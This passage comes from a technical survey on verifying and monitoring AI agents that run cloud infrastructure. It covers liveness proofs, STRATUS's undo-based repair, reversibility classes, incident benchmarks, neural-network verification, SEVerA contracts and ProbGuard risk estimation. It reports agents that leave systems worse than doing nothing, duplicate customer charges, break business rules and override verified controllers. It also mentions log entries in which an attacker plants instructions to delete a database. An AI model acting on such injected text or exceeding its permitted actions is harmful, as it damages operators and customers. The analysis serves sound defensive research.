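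They use TLA+ to support the liveness claim that the cluster eventually has the desired number of pods. They assume that the whole chain of controllers becomes connected infinitely often, each time for long enough to pass messages from one end to the other. Unlike Anvil's assumption, this allows faults to continue forever.

The printed TLA+ model is weaker evidence than it seems. It includes crashes and broken links, but its scaling commands are a finite list of increasing numbers, so it covers growth only, and the desired number is certain to stop changing. More seriously, the formula that defines the permitted runs has this form:

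*Spec* = *Init* ∧ □[*Next*] ∧ *Safety* ∧ ◇□*Convergence* ∧ *Fairness*

*Spec* includes convergence as one of its conditions, so checking whether runs that satisfy *Spec* converge would prove nothing. A useful check has to leave that condition out and test whether runs that meet the remaining conditions converge.

Without it, the printed model allows a short run that never converges. The autoscaler sends its last command, for three pods, and records the number as sent. The link breaks and the message is lost. When the link is restored, the autoscaler compares the desired number with the recorded one and sends nothing because they are equal. No other controller receives the command, so the three pods never appear, even though every controller is weakly fair. The fault may lie only in the model, because Qi and colleagues say the autoscaler in their design recomputes the number on every pass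 and doesn't need to store its last decision.

Other recent work tries to reduce the work of proving liveness. *Modular Responsiveness Verification of Rust Async Runtimes* (2026) notes that Anvil's users have to write the model and guide the proof by hand. It automates such proofs for a different kind of program, the libraries that schedule waiting tasks in Rust. *Federated Formal Verification* (2026) reports that a method using AI agents to write proofs can replace 26 unproved assumptions about Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of data in agreement, in seventeen hours instead of five to seven person-months. That is the developers' own figure. A proof checker reduces the risk of using AI here because it can reject a wrong proof whoever wrote it, but it can't check whether faults in a real data centre will pause for long enough.

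### An agent above a verified controller

An agent on Kubernetes can edit the description of a service instead of stopping and starting replicas itself. Built-in controllers then keep the right number and kind of pods running, according to the Kubernetes documentation. This makes it easier to prove that a change finishes. If the agent performs the steps, the proof has to assume that it keeps going, but it may stop halfway. Anvil's controllers, by contrast, start a new pass whenever the last one ends.

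The guarantee then depends on the agent not changing the description. Suppose a verified controller carries out the three-replica upgrade, and the agent asks for the new version. After four steps, two replicas are new. The agent decides that the upgrade is taking too long and asks for the old version again. Two steps later, only one replica is new. The agent asks for the new version again, and after another two steps, two are new. If the agent keeps switching, the service never matches either description. At least two replicas are always running. The controller also satisfies ESR throughout, because no description stays in place.

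The agent can also void the guarantee by editing objects that the controller manages. Its changes may then conflict with the controller's, and Anvil's proofs don't cover conflicts with programs missing from its environment model. For example, the controller may undo the agent's attempted repair each time. KUBEDIRECT prevents one form of this conflict by rejecting outside changes to the replica counts it manages.

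An engineer could refuse any new description until the cluster matches the current one. Each change would then finish before the next began, but if the agent asked for a version that can't start, nobody could withdraw the request. Limiting the number of edits instead would leave room to withdraw it. If every start succeeds and the agent may change the desired version at most *m* times after its first request, the controller needs at most 6(*m* + 1) steps, because it needs at most six steps to finish after each request. Once the agent reaches the limit, its last request stays in force even if it was a mistake.

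## Can a failed change always be undone?

An agent that makes a mistake with its last permitted edit needs a way to undo it. An action that takes the system from state *s* to state *s*′ is reversible if some sequence of transitions leads from *s*′ back to *s*.

In the guarded three-replica service, every action is reversible. The 48 transitions form 24 pairs of a stop and a start that undo each other, such as the steps from OOO to DOO and back. Under the stricter rules, each of the 24 remaining transitions lowers the score. This guarantees that the upgrade finishes, but it also makes every transition irreversible, because undoing one would require raising the score.

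Whether a change can be undone also depends on which details the model includes. A replica that stops loses its open connections and whatever it held in memory. If the model included these, it might have no path back to the original state.

### Transactional no-regression

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, base a safety property on undo. STRATUS is a system of four agents that repairs services on Kubernetes. One agent detects failures, one diagnoses them, one carries out repairs, and one undoes repairs that fail. The property, transactional no-regression, limits how bad a state the agents can leave behind. It measures a state by its severity:

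µ(*s*) = *w*₁|*A*| + *w*₂|*V*| + *w*₃|*L*|

Here *A* is the set of active alerts, *V* is the set of violated service-level agreements (promises to customers about things like speed), and *L* is the set of unhealthy machines. The weights are positive, severity is a whole number, and a complete outage has infinite severity.

The proof makes three assumptions:

- **One writer:** at most one agent at a time can change the system.
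- **Exact undo:** undoing a failed repair restores the recorded starting state exactly.
- **Bounded length:** a repair contains at most *K* commands.

Chen and colleagues set *K* to 20 because success rates levelled off after about 15 steps. Their choice does not account for how much disruption customers can tolerate.

Each repair is a transaction. The repair agent records the current state, runs its commands and measures the severity again. If the system hasn't crashed and the severity is no higher than before, the repair commits, which means that its changes stay. Otherwise the undo agent restores the recorded state. Chen and colleagues give these examples:

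| Repair | Severity along the way | Decision | Severity before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move work off a machine | 12 → 18 → 9 | commit | 12 → 9 |
| Upgrade a service | 15 → 22 → 11 | commit | 15 → 11 |
| Upgrade to a faulty version | 15 → 24 → 30 | undo | 15 → 15 |

Let *b* be the severity when the agents first detect the failure. The lemma is that every state outside a transaction has severity at most *b*, and the proof is by induction. The first state has severity *b*. Suppose the current state has severity at most *b*. If an agent only reads, the state stays the same. If a repair commits, the new severity is no higher than the old one. If a repair fails, exact undo restores the old state. The bound therefore holds after any number of repairs.

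### What happens inside the transaction

The lemma covers only the states that STRATUS's other agents observe between repairs, but customers also experience the states during a repair. They experience the severity of 18 on the way from 12 to 9, and the severity of 30 before the undo. The successful upgrade in the table scales a service to zero replicas, patches it and scales it back to three. It commits even though the service was completely down while being patched. The guard in the three-replica example would have blocked this upgrade at the second stop.

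During a repair, the severity can rise to any level short of a complete outage and stay there for any length of time, because *K* counts commands, not minutes. Suppose the states with severity 24 and 30 last five minutes each. Compared with staying at 15, the failed upgrade adds 9 × 5 + 15 × 5 = 120 severity-minutes. Ten such attempts add 1,200, even though the severity returns to 15 after each repair.

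The proof also assumes that only agents change the system. On a live system, a machine can fail while an agent is reading a log, and the severity can then exceed *b* even though no agent has attempted a repair. If the machine fails during a repair, undoing the agent's commands won't fix the machine. The one-writer rule covers only STRATUS's own agents, so other programs can still interfere, as happened with the two agents that each stopped a replica.

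A committed repair can also cause harm that the score doesn't measure. The score has no term for lost data, and a setting that will fill a disk next week may raise no alert today. Chen and colleagues argue that without their property, nothing ensures that someone finds and reverts such delayed effects. But the commit rule only compares severities, so it would also allow changes that cause them.

Because the rule accepts equal severity, an agent could commit one useless repair after another and stay at a severity of 15. If the rule required each commit to lower severity, severity would be a ranking function, and a system starting at 15 could have at most 15 commits. But this stricter rule would reject a harmless repair that makes a later one possible.

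Failed repairs need a separate limit because they leave the severity unchanged. STRATUS allows nine retries, so it makes at most ten attempts of up to 20 commands each. It then stops, even if the system is still as broken as it was at the start.

### How exact is the undo?

STRATUS saves the state of each object before changing it and puts the saved states on a stack. Suppose the agent deletes a pod and then patches a deployment twice. The undo agent works backwards, restoring the deployment as it was before the second patch, then as it was before the first, and finally the pod. If it worked in the opposite order, the first patch would still be in place at the end.

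STRATUS blocks or replaces commands that have no undo. For example, it moves files to a backup volume instead of deleting them, and it blocks the deletion of a namespace, which is a group of Kubernetes objects. Chen and colleagues concede that perfect undo remains difficult in practice, especially for data inside applications and interactions with outside systems, and that their rules may miss some destructive commands.

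Undoing a change in Kubernetes only writes the old description back, and the system must then change to match it. If the old version of the program is no longer available, the undo restores the description but not the service. The lemma is a safety property, so it does not guarantee that the system will eventually match the restored description, which is the liveness property that exact undo depends on.

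A guard can also block an undo. Suppose an agent upgrades replica one, replica three crashes, and the new version turns out to be faulty. To undo the upgrade, the agent has to stop replica one, but the guard blocks this while replica three is down. If replica three won't start, the agent can't complete the undo without leaving only one replica running.

Some failures, called metastable, continue after their cause is gone. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulates one in a hotel booking application. Requests time out after 50 milliseconds, and the application retries them up to 30 times. A brief shortage of processor time makes all requests time out together, and the retries keep the system overloaded. An agent whose change caused the shortage could undo the change exactly and still leave the application unusable. The disruption at AWS similarly continued after engineers had repaired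 DynamoDB's addresses.

### Repairs with and without undo

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on two sets of simulated cloud failures, AIOpsLab and ITBench. With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, it repaired 9 of 13 failures on AIOpsLab and 9 of 18 on ITBench. The benchmarks' own agents, using the same model, repaired 46.2% and 9.2%. To see what undo contributed, the team also tested reduced versions of STRATUS:

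| Version | AIOpsLab | ITBench |
|---|---|---|
| Retry after undo | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| No retry | 15.4% | 11.1% |
| Retry without undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |

On AIOpsLab, retrying after undoing a failed repair solved seven more problems than a single attempt, while retrying without undoing it solved one more. Chen and colleagues conclude that failed repairs make a system progressively harder to repair. This is plausible, but the advantage of undo is six problems in one small benchmark. The full system's result was also sensitive to temperature, a setting that controls randomness in the model's output. Raising it from 0 to 0.2 lowered the success rate to 51.3%.

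On ITBench, undo made no difference to the success rate. In eight of the 18 problems, STRATUS could clear the fault by restarting the failing pods, because the program that injected faults didn't recognise their replacements. Chen and colleagues warn that restarting may not work on real systems, especially when the cause is a wrong setting or defective hardware.

SREGym closes this loophole by checking the state of the running system instead of its alerts. It contains 90 problems, and some of its developers had also worked on STRATUS. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, STRATUS repaired the failure in 78.5% of runs, the highest rate of any agent tested. Clark and colleagues attribute this result to undo and retry. However, the coding agent Claude Code reached 75.6% with the same model and without STRATUS's undo agent. When the benchmark added unrelated minor disturbances, STRATUS fell to 61.1%, while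 Claude Code reached 76.3%. The two agents differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of undo.

Much of STRATUS's high score comes from familiar kinds of failure. With Sonnet 4.6, it repaired 83.3% of the problems taken from AIOpsLab and ITBench without the disturbances. On 13 problems with new kinds of failure, such as disk errors and metastable overload, it repaired 59.0% without the disturbances and 30.8% with them.

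Much of this repair work is trial and error. Without disturbances, STRATUS repaired 61.5% of the failures it had diagnosed wrongly. It averaged 3.82 attempts after a wrong diagnosis, compared with 1.88 after a correct one. An agent relies more on the undo being exact as it makes more attempts on a live system.

Undoing a change is harder still when several things are broken at once. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a running system with about sixty overlapping faults per run. The agents could act every two minutes, and the benchmark removed each fault after four to twelve minutes. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, mostly for linking alerts to faults and locating the causes. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active. STRATUS was not among the ten, and the load was deliberately heavier than in a typical hour of production.

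Tian and colleagues also added up the failed and slow requests over each whole run. This total includes the harm that transactional no-regression leaves out. With the model Kimi K2.5, four agents each produced 124% to 151% as much degradation as a run where nobody acted. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the same four agents produced less degradation than no action. An agent can therefore leave customers worse off than if it had done nothing, and whether it does can depend on the model.

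In two of the runs, the benchmark deployed a service with a bad version tag, and the correct fix was to roll the service back. One agent did so three minutes after the fault began, and the service recovered within another five minutes. Claude Code also found the right service, but it first tried two settings that didn't work and a patch that the benchmark's rules rejected. It rolled the service back only two minutes before the benchmark removed the fault, which was too late for the repair to take effect.

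### Restoring a state or compensating for an effect

Some effects cannot be undone exactly. A company that charges a customer by mistake can compensate them with a refund, but this does not restore the earlier state, because the refund is another payment and the customer has gone without the money in the meantime.

A saga, an idea from database research, splits a long change into steps and gives each one a compensating action. If the fourth step fails, a program runs the compensating actions for the third, second and first steps, in that order. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that each compensating action is a separate operation that needs its own permissions and can fail.

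*Revisable by Design* (2026) gives formal definitions. An action *a* is reversible if there is an action *a*⁻¹ such that

exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id

An action *a* is reversible if it has an exact inverse *a*⁻¹, so that running *a* and then *a*⁻¹ has no overall effect. It is compensable if it has no exact inverse but another action can bring about an acceptable state. It is irreversible if no compensation exists or compensation would cost too much. These definitions concern an action's effects outside the agent's conversation. A developer can always cut the conversation back to an earlier point, but that doesn't restore a database the agent has deleted.

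Applied to common actions, the definitions give the following classes:

| Action | Possible remedy | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Change a setting after saving the old value | Write the old value back | reversible |
| Delete a database after copying it | Restore the copy | reversible for the data in the copy |
| Delete a database without a copy | None | irreversible |
| Charge a customer | Refund the money | compensable |
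| Send an email | Send a correction | compensable if a correction is enough |
| Reveal a password | Change the password | access is compensable, disclosure is irreversible |

Changing a leaked password blocks further logins with it, but doesn't erase what someone has already read or copied. In a model that records what outsiders know, no transition removes anything from that record, so no later action can restore the state before a leak. A system can therefore satisfy a specification that forbids leaks only by preventing them.

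Whether deleted data can be restored depends on what someone did before the deletion. *Supporting Undoability in Systems Operations*, by Weber, Wada and colleagues (2013), used the accidental deletion of a virtual disk to explain why cloud administrators need undo. *CoAgent* (2026) describes tools that save what an undo will need before they act. For example, such a tool copies a database's structure and rows before deleting the database. The copy also has to survive the deletion, which PocketOS's volume backups did not.

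Restoring old settings doesn't always reverse the effects of changing them. In *Automatic Undo for Cloud Management via AI Planning*, Weber, Wada and colleagues (2012) note that a new autoscaling rule can change how many machines are running, and that attaching a disk to a running machine is easy but detaching it may not be. Their undo system therefore uses a planning program to find a way to return to the earlier state, instead of just reversing each command.

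*Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning* (Daum, Torralba and colleagues, 2016) gives a method for checking in advance whether an action can be undone. The method can also check a weaker condition, whether it is always possible to get back to a state at least as good as the original. This condition suits repairs, which should not restore the original fault.

Another approach is to delay irreversible actions. *Cordon* (2026) holds an agent's outside effects, such as messages, until the whole task has passed its checks. If the checks fail, no messages have been sent, so there is nothing to compensate for. Holding messages doesn't work when the agent needs a reply to continue. It also can't undo a message after its release, so the checks still have to be right.

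Compensation gets harder when other programs build on an action's results. Suppose one agent creates a database and another stores customer records in it. Deleting the database would compensate for the first agent's action but also destroy the customer records. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lists coordination in such cases as an open problem. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) warns that a language model asked to find a compensating action may hallucinate one.

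A system that allows only reversible actions also needs correct labels for which actions are reversible. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, rated the reversibility of 536 agent tools on a five-level scale, considering the arguments passed to each. Their draft ratings differed from those implied by the tools' own annotations for 118 of 481 comparable tools. One reviewer, assisted by AI, approved 148 ratings, of which only 75 matched the draft. Given this disagreement, such a system could easily treat an irreversible action as reversible.

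An experiment on changes to AI agents themselves shows why saved copies matter. In *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, Wang and Qi (2026) edited a customer-service agent's instructions and then tried to undo the edits. Restoring the saved instructions brought the agent's behaviour back to within normal variation. When a model had to write the undo without a saved copy, the share of tasks with their original outcome was 16 percentage points lower than normal variation would explain. While the edits were live, they changed the outcome of 17% of tasks beyond normal variation, and restoring the instructions did not change the outcomes of tasks already completed.

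### When the agent doesn't know what happened

To undo an action, an agent first has to know whether it took effect. Suppose an agent submits a $1,200 subscription renewal and loses its connection before getting a reply. Trying again charges the customer twice if the payment went through, and issuing a refund gives away $1,200 if it didn't.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents recover from such faults. It ran each task twice under the same conditions, once normally and once with a fault. Despite its name, the benchmark mostly tests retries. It left out sagas and checkpoints, and did not test faults during compensation.

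In the main study, two small Llama models completed 83.5% of tasks normally. When the reply to a successful action was lost, they recovered in only 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise complete. Simply retrying the action duplicated its effects in 53.3% of runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 completed about 79% of tasks normally, but recovered in only 21.5% of cases by simply retrying. The main study used only 12 tasks, so these rates have wide margins of error, but the newer models still had the problem.

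To prevent duplicates, the agent can attach a unique label, called an idempotency key, to a request, and the server then ignores any later request with the same key. Only three of the 12 tasks used servers that supported such keys. When Sah and colleagues added support to all 12, Gemini and GLM recovered in 97.2% of cases without any duplicates. Some commands, such as "set the number of replicas to three", are harmless to repeat even without a key, but repeating "add one replica" adds another.

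The timing of a fault matters as much as the method of recovery. On four tasks with several parts, Gemini and GLM recovered at these rates:

| Method | Fault before the change | Fault during the change | Fault after the change, reply lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try again | 77.2% | 0.0% | 43.1% |
| Try again with idempotency keys | 77.4% | 0.0% | 46.0% |
| Keep a local record, then try again | 76.7% | 0.0% | 45.6% |
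| Check the system, then try again | 76.9% | 25.9% | 75.0% |

Sah and colleagues added the last method after seeing the main results, so it needs an independent test. Checking works well after a complete change because the agent can see whether the action took effect. After a partial change, it helped with only one of the four tasks, where the agent found that the new version of a service was already running, skipped the second deployment and redirected the traffic. In another task, an interrupted Git command had left a lock file that blocked every later attempt, and an agent can't finish such a change until someone removes the file.

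## Can a learned policy itself be verified?

The guard in the three-replica service works under any policy. Another approach is to prove a property of the policy itself, for example that the agent never tries to stop a replica while only two are running. Researchers have proved properties like this for small neural networks that control video streams and network traffic. Their methods don't extend to a large language model that operates infrastructure, partly because the model is too large.

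### A query about a network

A neural network computes its output using numbers called weights, which training adjusts. Suppose a tiny network decides when to stop a replica for the upgrade. Its inputs are the number of running replicas, *r*, and the load, *u*, which goes from 0 (idle) to 1 (full). It has two neurons, *h*₁ and *h*₂, and one output, *y*:

*h*₁ = max(0, *r* − 1.5)

*h*₂ = max(0, *u*)

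*y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂ − 0.3

The agent stops a replica if *y* is positive. The function max(0, *x*), called ReLU, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

A verification query combines a condition on the input, the network's equations and the negation of the desired output. Here the input condition is 0 ≤ *r* ≤ 2 and 0 ≤ *u* ≤ 1, and the negated output condition is *y* > 0. As with the firewall, any solution is a counterexample, and the property is proved if no solution exists. This query has a solution at *r* = 2 and *u* = 0.1, where the neurons are 0.5 and 0.1, so *y* = 0.1. The agent would stop one of the last two replicas because the load is light.

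Suppose more training changes the −0.3 to −0.6. While at most two replicas are running, *h*₁ is at most 0.5 and *h*₂ is at least 0, so *y* is at most −0.1 and the query has no solution. With three running, *y* = 0.9 − *u*, so the agent can still start the upgrade when the load is below 0.9. Without a guard, this policy keeps at least two replicas running as long as *r* is correct and replicas go down only when the agent stops them. If *r* is out of date, two agents with this policy can stop two replicas.

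Each ReLU neuron outputs either zero or its input, and a solver may have to consider both cases. A network with 48 neurons has up to 2⁴⁸ combinations of cases, about 281 trillion, which equals the number of packets in the firewall example. Solvers can rule out many combinations at once, but the time they need can still grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

### Repeated decisions and whiRL 2.0

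A single query covers one decision, but on a live system, the response to each action becomes part of the agent's next input. To check *k* steps, the solver needs *k* copies of the network, linked by a model of how the system can respond. Checking five steps of a 48-neuron network therefore involves 240 neurons.

whiRL 2.0, which Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) presented in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, was an early tool for proving properties of repeated decisions. It searches for violations with bounded model checking and tries to prove their absence with *k*-induction. For a liveness property, let *G*(*x*) mean that state *x* is good, and let *T* allow every response of the system to the network's choice. The query is:

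*T*(*x*₁, *x*₂) ∧ … ∧ *T*(*x*ₖ₋₁, *x*ₖ) ∧ ¬*G*(*x*₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬*G*(*x*ₖ)

If it has no solution, any *k* states in a row in a run include a good one. This is stronger than guaranteeing that a run "eventually" reaches a good state, because it limits the wait.

Amir and colleagues studied three controllers trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward. Aurora sets how fast a computer sends data. It has 30 inputs (three measurements for each of its last ten decisions), 48 hidden neurons and one output. Pensieve picks the resolution of the next few seconds of a video and has 25 inputs. DeepRM assigns processors and memory to waiting jobs.

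| Controller | Property | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | If conditions stay excellent, it eventually raises its rate | proved, *k* = 2 | a few seconds |
| Aurora | If conditions stay poor, it eventually lowers its rate | proved, *k* = 5 | about 4.5 hours |
| Aurora | It never lowers its rate in excellent conditions | refuted by the tool's first version | not given |
| Pensieve | In excellent conditions, it raises the resolution before the download ends | refuted by the tool's first version | not given |
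| Pensieve | In poor conditions, it lowers the resolution before the download ends | proved under assumptions, *k* = 1 | about 20 minutes |
| DeepRM | With everything free and small jobs waiting, it never prefers to wait | proved | a few seconds |
| DeepRM | With nothing free, it prefers to wait | refuted in every case | a few seconds |

The formulas are narrower than these descriptions. For Aurora, "poor" means that data enters the network at least twice as fast as it arrives, while delays stay low. The Pensieve proof assumes that each 4-second piece of video takes between 4 and 15 seconds to download, in steps of 0.1 seconds. The formula in the paper's appendix requires only that the highest resolution never be the neural network's top choice.

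The DeepRM result shows how a proof can expose a bad policy. When the queue holds five identical jobs, the network always ranks starting job two above waiting, however busy the machines are. The first version of the tool had found isolated examples of DeepRM trying to start jobs with no resources free. The proof showed that it does so in every such state where the queue holds five identical jobs.

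Amir and colleagues also trained several versions of Aurora on the same data until they earned similar rewards. Some versions went wrong only when the highest and lowest values of one measurement differed by at least a factor of two. Whether the others went wrong depended on the absolute values. The training rewards would not have shown this difference.

### Small changes in the input

An engineer often can't say what the right action is in each state, but can say how two decisions should compare. If a measurement changes by 1%, for instance, the action shouldn't change drastically. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, verify properties of this form:

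for all *x* in *X* and all permitted *s*: *f*(π(*x*), π(*x* + *s*)) ≤ *d*

Here π(*x*) is the action that the policy chooses for input *x*, *s* is a small change in the input, and *f* measures how much the action changes. A robustness property limits how much the action can change in either direction. A monotonicity property forbids a change in the wrong direction, such as choosing a much lower video resolution when the connection gets faster.

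The diffRL tool links two copies of the network, one for *x* and one for *x* + *s*, and runs a separate query for each forbidden pair of actions. Pensieve has six resolutions, and six of the possible pairs are drops of three or more levels, so the monotonicity property needs six queries. The property holds if no query has a solution. Three solvers based on different methods work on the queries, with a limit of 600 seconds each, and a query that none of them finishes counts as "unknown".

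The solvers found a counterexample for CMARS, a controller that divides radio capacity among groups of users. In a lightly loaded network, changing the inputs by at most 0.001 (on a scale from 0 to 1) raised the allocation from 3 units to 29. Random tests would be unlikely to find this case.

For a version of Aurora with 9 inputs, all three solvers proved all three properties when each input was limited to 70% of its range. Over the full ranges, one solver found violations of all three properties and the other two ran out of time. The restricted region is only about 4% of the input space by volume (0.7⁹). A proof for that region is still useful if the real inputs stay inside it, but someone has to check that they do.

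Even among networks this small, size affects how many queries solvers can resolve. Zangooei and colleagues compared two versions of Pensieve, with 103,174 and 27,142 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The smaller version earned nearly the same reward but left about 45% fewer queries unresolved. About 60% of the queries resolved for the larger version were each resolved by only one solver. An engineer who wants a proof therefore has good reason to train the smallest network that performs well enough.

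These proofs cover any single decision within the input range, whatever happened before it. They don't establish that the decisions are good, since a network that always chooses the same action is perfectly robust. They also assume that the controller takes the action with the highest score. Aurora draws its action at random around a mean, so the properties restrict only the mean. With a mean of 0.25, which would raise the rate, and Aurora's standard deviation of 0.5, the sampled action lowers the rate about 31% of the time.

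### Training with a verifier in the loop

A network that fails verification may fail again after ordinary retraining. *C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the verifier during training. It starts from Orca, a learned controller that adjusts how much data a sender may have in transit by multiplying the amount a conventional algorithm suggests by a factor between ¼ and 4. In one test, noise of at most 5% in the measured delay made Orca send far too little data on a link with spare capacity.

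C3's verifier passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. In the tiny replica network with −0.3, *r* from 0 to 2 gives *h*₁ from 0 to 0.5, and *u* from 0 to 1 gives *h*₂ from 0 to 1. The output *y* is therefore between −1.3 and 0.2. The property requires *y* ≤ 0, so the upper bound is 0.2 too high. If a training step changes −0.3 to −0.4, the bound is still too high, but only by 0.1. A yes-or-no verifier would return "no" both times, so its result wouldn't show the improvement. C3's reward includes how far the bound is above 0, so training improves the provable worst case along with average performance.

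The computed range is an over-approximation, so a range inside the permitted one is a proof, but a good network can fail the check.

A C3 certificate proves that, for one set of weights and a stated range of inputs, the controller's decision stays within a permitted range. For example, the controller must not increase the amount of data in transit after a period of long delays. The verifier uses ranges only for the inputs the property mentions and fixed values for the rest, so a certificate about delays does not automatically cover every rate of packet loss. The extra reward doesn't force the property to hold everywhere. Yang and colleagues claim to certify large parts of the input space. They also report 95th-percentile delays up to 78% shorter than Orca's, but they measured this on test networks and no certificate guarantees it.

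Further training can invalidate any proof about particular weights. If the −0.6 in the replica network becomes −0.4, the agent again stops one of the last two replicas at very low load. Zangooei and colleagues found that some queries the solvers had proved safe for Pensieve became unsafe later in training. For a small controller, an engineer can rerun the verifier after each update. A company that rents a language model from a provider usually can't do this, because it has no access to the weights.

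### Why the methods stop short of language models

Qwen3-8B, a small language model by current standards, has about 8 billion parameters, roughly 78,000 times as many as the larger version of Pensieve, and solvers already left some of Pensieve's queries unresolved. Language models also rely heavily on softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities, which Zangooei and colleagues describe as difficult for current verifiers to encode.

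The next obstacle is writing the query, and faster solvers would not remove it. Aurora's inputs are numbers with a fixed meaning, so "excellent conditions" translates directly into a formula about delays and losses. A language model reads text, so the matching condition for the three-replica service would be "every text from which it follows that only two replicas are running". That includes tables, log files, and a colleague's complaints, any of which may contain errors. No formula defines this set, and that is a bigger problem than the number of possible texts. A solver easily handled 281 trillion packets because the firewall's rules gave every bit of a packet a meaning.

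Verification is harder when a policy makes repeated decisions. A language model runs its whole network for each token, a small piece of text, so a proof about a 50-token command would have to cover 50 linked copies of the network. A repair with ten such commands brings that to 500, not counting any reasoning the model writes in between. The results of each command also become part of the next input, so the engineer would have to specify which texts a tool can return. The proof doesn't cover texts the specification leaves out, but if the specification allows any text, the proof has to cover log entries in which an attacker has written instructions to delete the database.

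Random sampling causes a more basic problem. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so with plain sampling every possible command has some chance of appearing. A state counts as reachable however unlikely it is, so an agent that samples this way can reach every state that its permissions and the system allow. Any claim that it never sends a certain command is false, whatever its weights are. Always choosing the most likely token, or discarding unlikely ones, avoids this problem but leaves the others.

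### SEVerA and agents that modify themselves

Some agents rewrite their own programs and retrain the models that those programs call, so a proof about one set of weights would soon stop applying. Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, say that fully verifying a program built on large language models is intractable, and instead prove a property that doesn't depend on the weights.

In SEVerA, a language model writes the agent's program. Every call the program makes to a model goes through a wrapper with a contract, a condition that the output must satisfy. The wrapper takes up to five outputs from the model and returns the first that passes a check. If none passes, it runs a fallback, a conventional program that a verifier has already proved to satisfy the contract. The verifier also uses the contracts to prove that the whole program meets its specification.

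For the three-replica service, the contract could be "a stop is allowed only when three replicas are running", and the fallback could be "wait". Whatever the model proposes, the wrapper returns either an action that passed the check or "wait", and both satisfy the contract.

In symbols, with Φ for the condition on the input, Ψ for the contract and θ for the model's weights, each wrapped call *f* satisfies:

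∀θ. ∀*x*. Φ(*x*) ⇒ Ψ(*x*, *f*_θ(*x*))

Retraining can't break the guarantee because it holds for all θ. In one experiment, the agent had to turn school maths problems into formulas, and the contract required correctly formed expressions. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B raised accuracy from 53.2% to 66.0%, and no output broke the contract before or after fine-tuning.

The team also tested customer-service agents that have to follow a company's rules on refunds and bookings. Qwen3-8B alone broke the rules in 76.3% of conversations in a simulated shop and 68.4% at a simulated airline. With SEVerA it broke none, because a checker had to approve each tool call. It resolved 53.6% of the shop requests and 52.6% of the airline requests, leaving nearly half unresolved.

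SEVerA proves only that the program's outputs satisfy the written contracts, for all valid inputs and all weights. The proof assumes that the library functions behave as described and that the verified program is translated correctly into Python. It also does not verify the policy itself, since an agent whose model fails every check and always waits would satisfy the same theorem.

### Estimating the risk

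Even without a proof that a language model avoids a harmful action, an engineer can estimate how often it takes one. ProbGuard (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) makes such an estimate while the agent is running. Experts choose a few yes-or-no facts about the system, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen" for a household robot. Each combination of answers is one abstract state. ProbGuard counts how often the agent moves from each state to each other state in recorded runs, and turns the counts into probabilities. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one.

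ProbGuard also assigns some probability to possible moves that never occurred in the recorded runs. If the agent moved from state *i* to state *j* in *n*ᵢⱼ of *n*ᵢ visits, and *m* moves are possible from *i*, the estimate is (*n*ᵢⱼ + 1) / (*n*ᵢ + *m*). Suppose that when two replicas are running, the agent can either start the third or stop another, and that it started the third all 200 times this state occurred in recorded upgrades. The estimated chance of a stop is (0 + 1) / (200 + 2), about 0.5%. An upgrade passes through this state three times, so the estimated risk for the whole upgrade is about 1.5%. If the engineer has set the limit at 1%, ProbGuard intervenes before the agent stops any replica.

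In tests with a household agent built on GPT-4o-mini, adding a warning to the prompt whenever the risk was too high reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37%. The agent completed 80.4% as many tasks as it did without monitoring. Stopping the agent instead of warning it reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but the agent completed fewer tasks than it did with warnings.

The statistical guarantee is that, with a chosen confidence, the estimated probability of staying safe differs from the true one by at most ε. It holds only if every abstract state is visited enough times, which can take far more data than anyone can record. For self-driving cars, one factor in the required number of visits exceeds 100 trillion, so Wang, Poskitt and colleagues switched to a narrower guarantee that needs less data. They still recorded only 30 runs per scenario, which they acknowledge is too few to certify the models.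 The monitor is useful as an alarm, though, because it warned of every violation in the seven scenarios they report.

The guarantee also assumes that the Markov chain describes the agent, but a language model's next action can depend on everything in its context. An agent that has already failed twice to start a replica may act differently from one that has just arrived in the same abstract state, yet the chain assigns both the same risk.

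A simpler method is to count failures in test runs, as Wang, Alam and colleagues did in their incident replications. Suppose an agent completes 3,000 independent test runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 0.1%, which is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. (Their two-sided interval gives a slightly higher limit, 0.13%.)

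At 0.1% per change, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 changes is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The true rate may be much lower, but 3,000 clean runs can't rule out a rate of 0.1%. To lower the limit on the chance of any failure in 1,000 changes to 1%, the engineer would need about 298,000 clean runs, which would take more than five and a half years if run one after another at ten minutes each.

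The runs also have to be independent. Repeating 30 scenarios 100 times each gives 3,000 runs but shows little about a thirty-first scenario.

The limit applies only if the live system resembles the tests. Suppose the agent fails only when a replica crashes during an upgrade, and in half of those cases. If a replica crashes in one test run in 10,000, the failure rate in testing is 0.005%, and 3,000 runs have an 86% chance of showing no failures. If the company then moves to less reliable machines, where a replica crashes in one upgrade in 50, the failure rate rises to 1%, ten times the upper limit, even though the agent has not changed.

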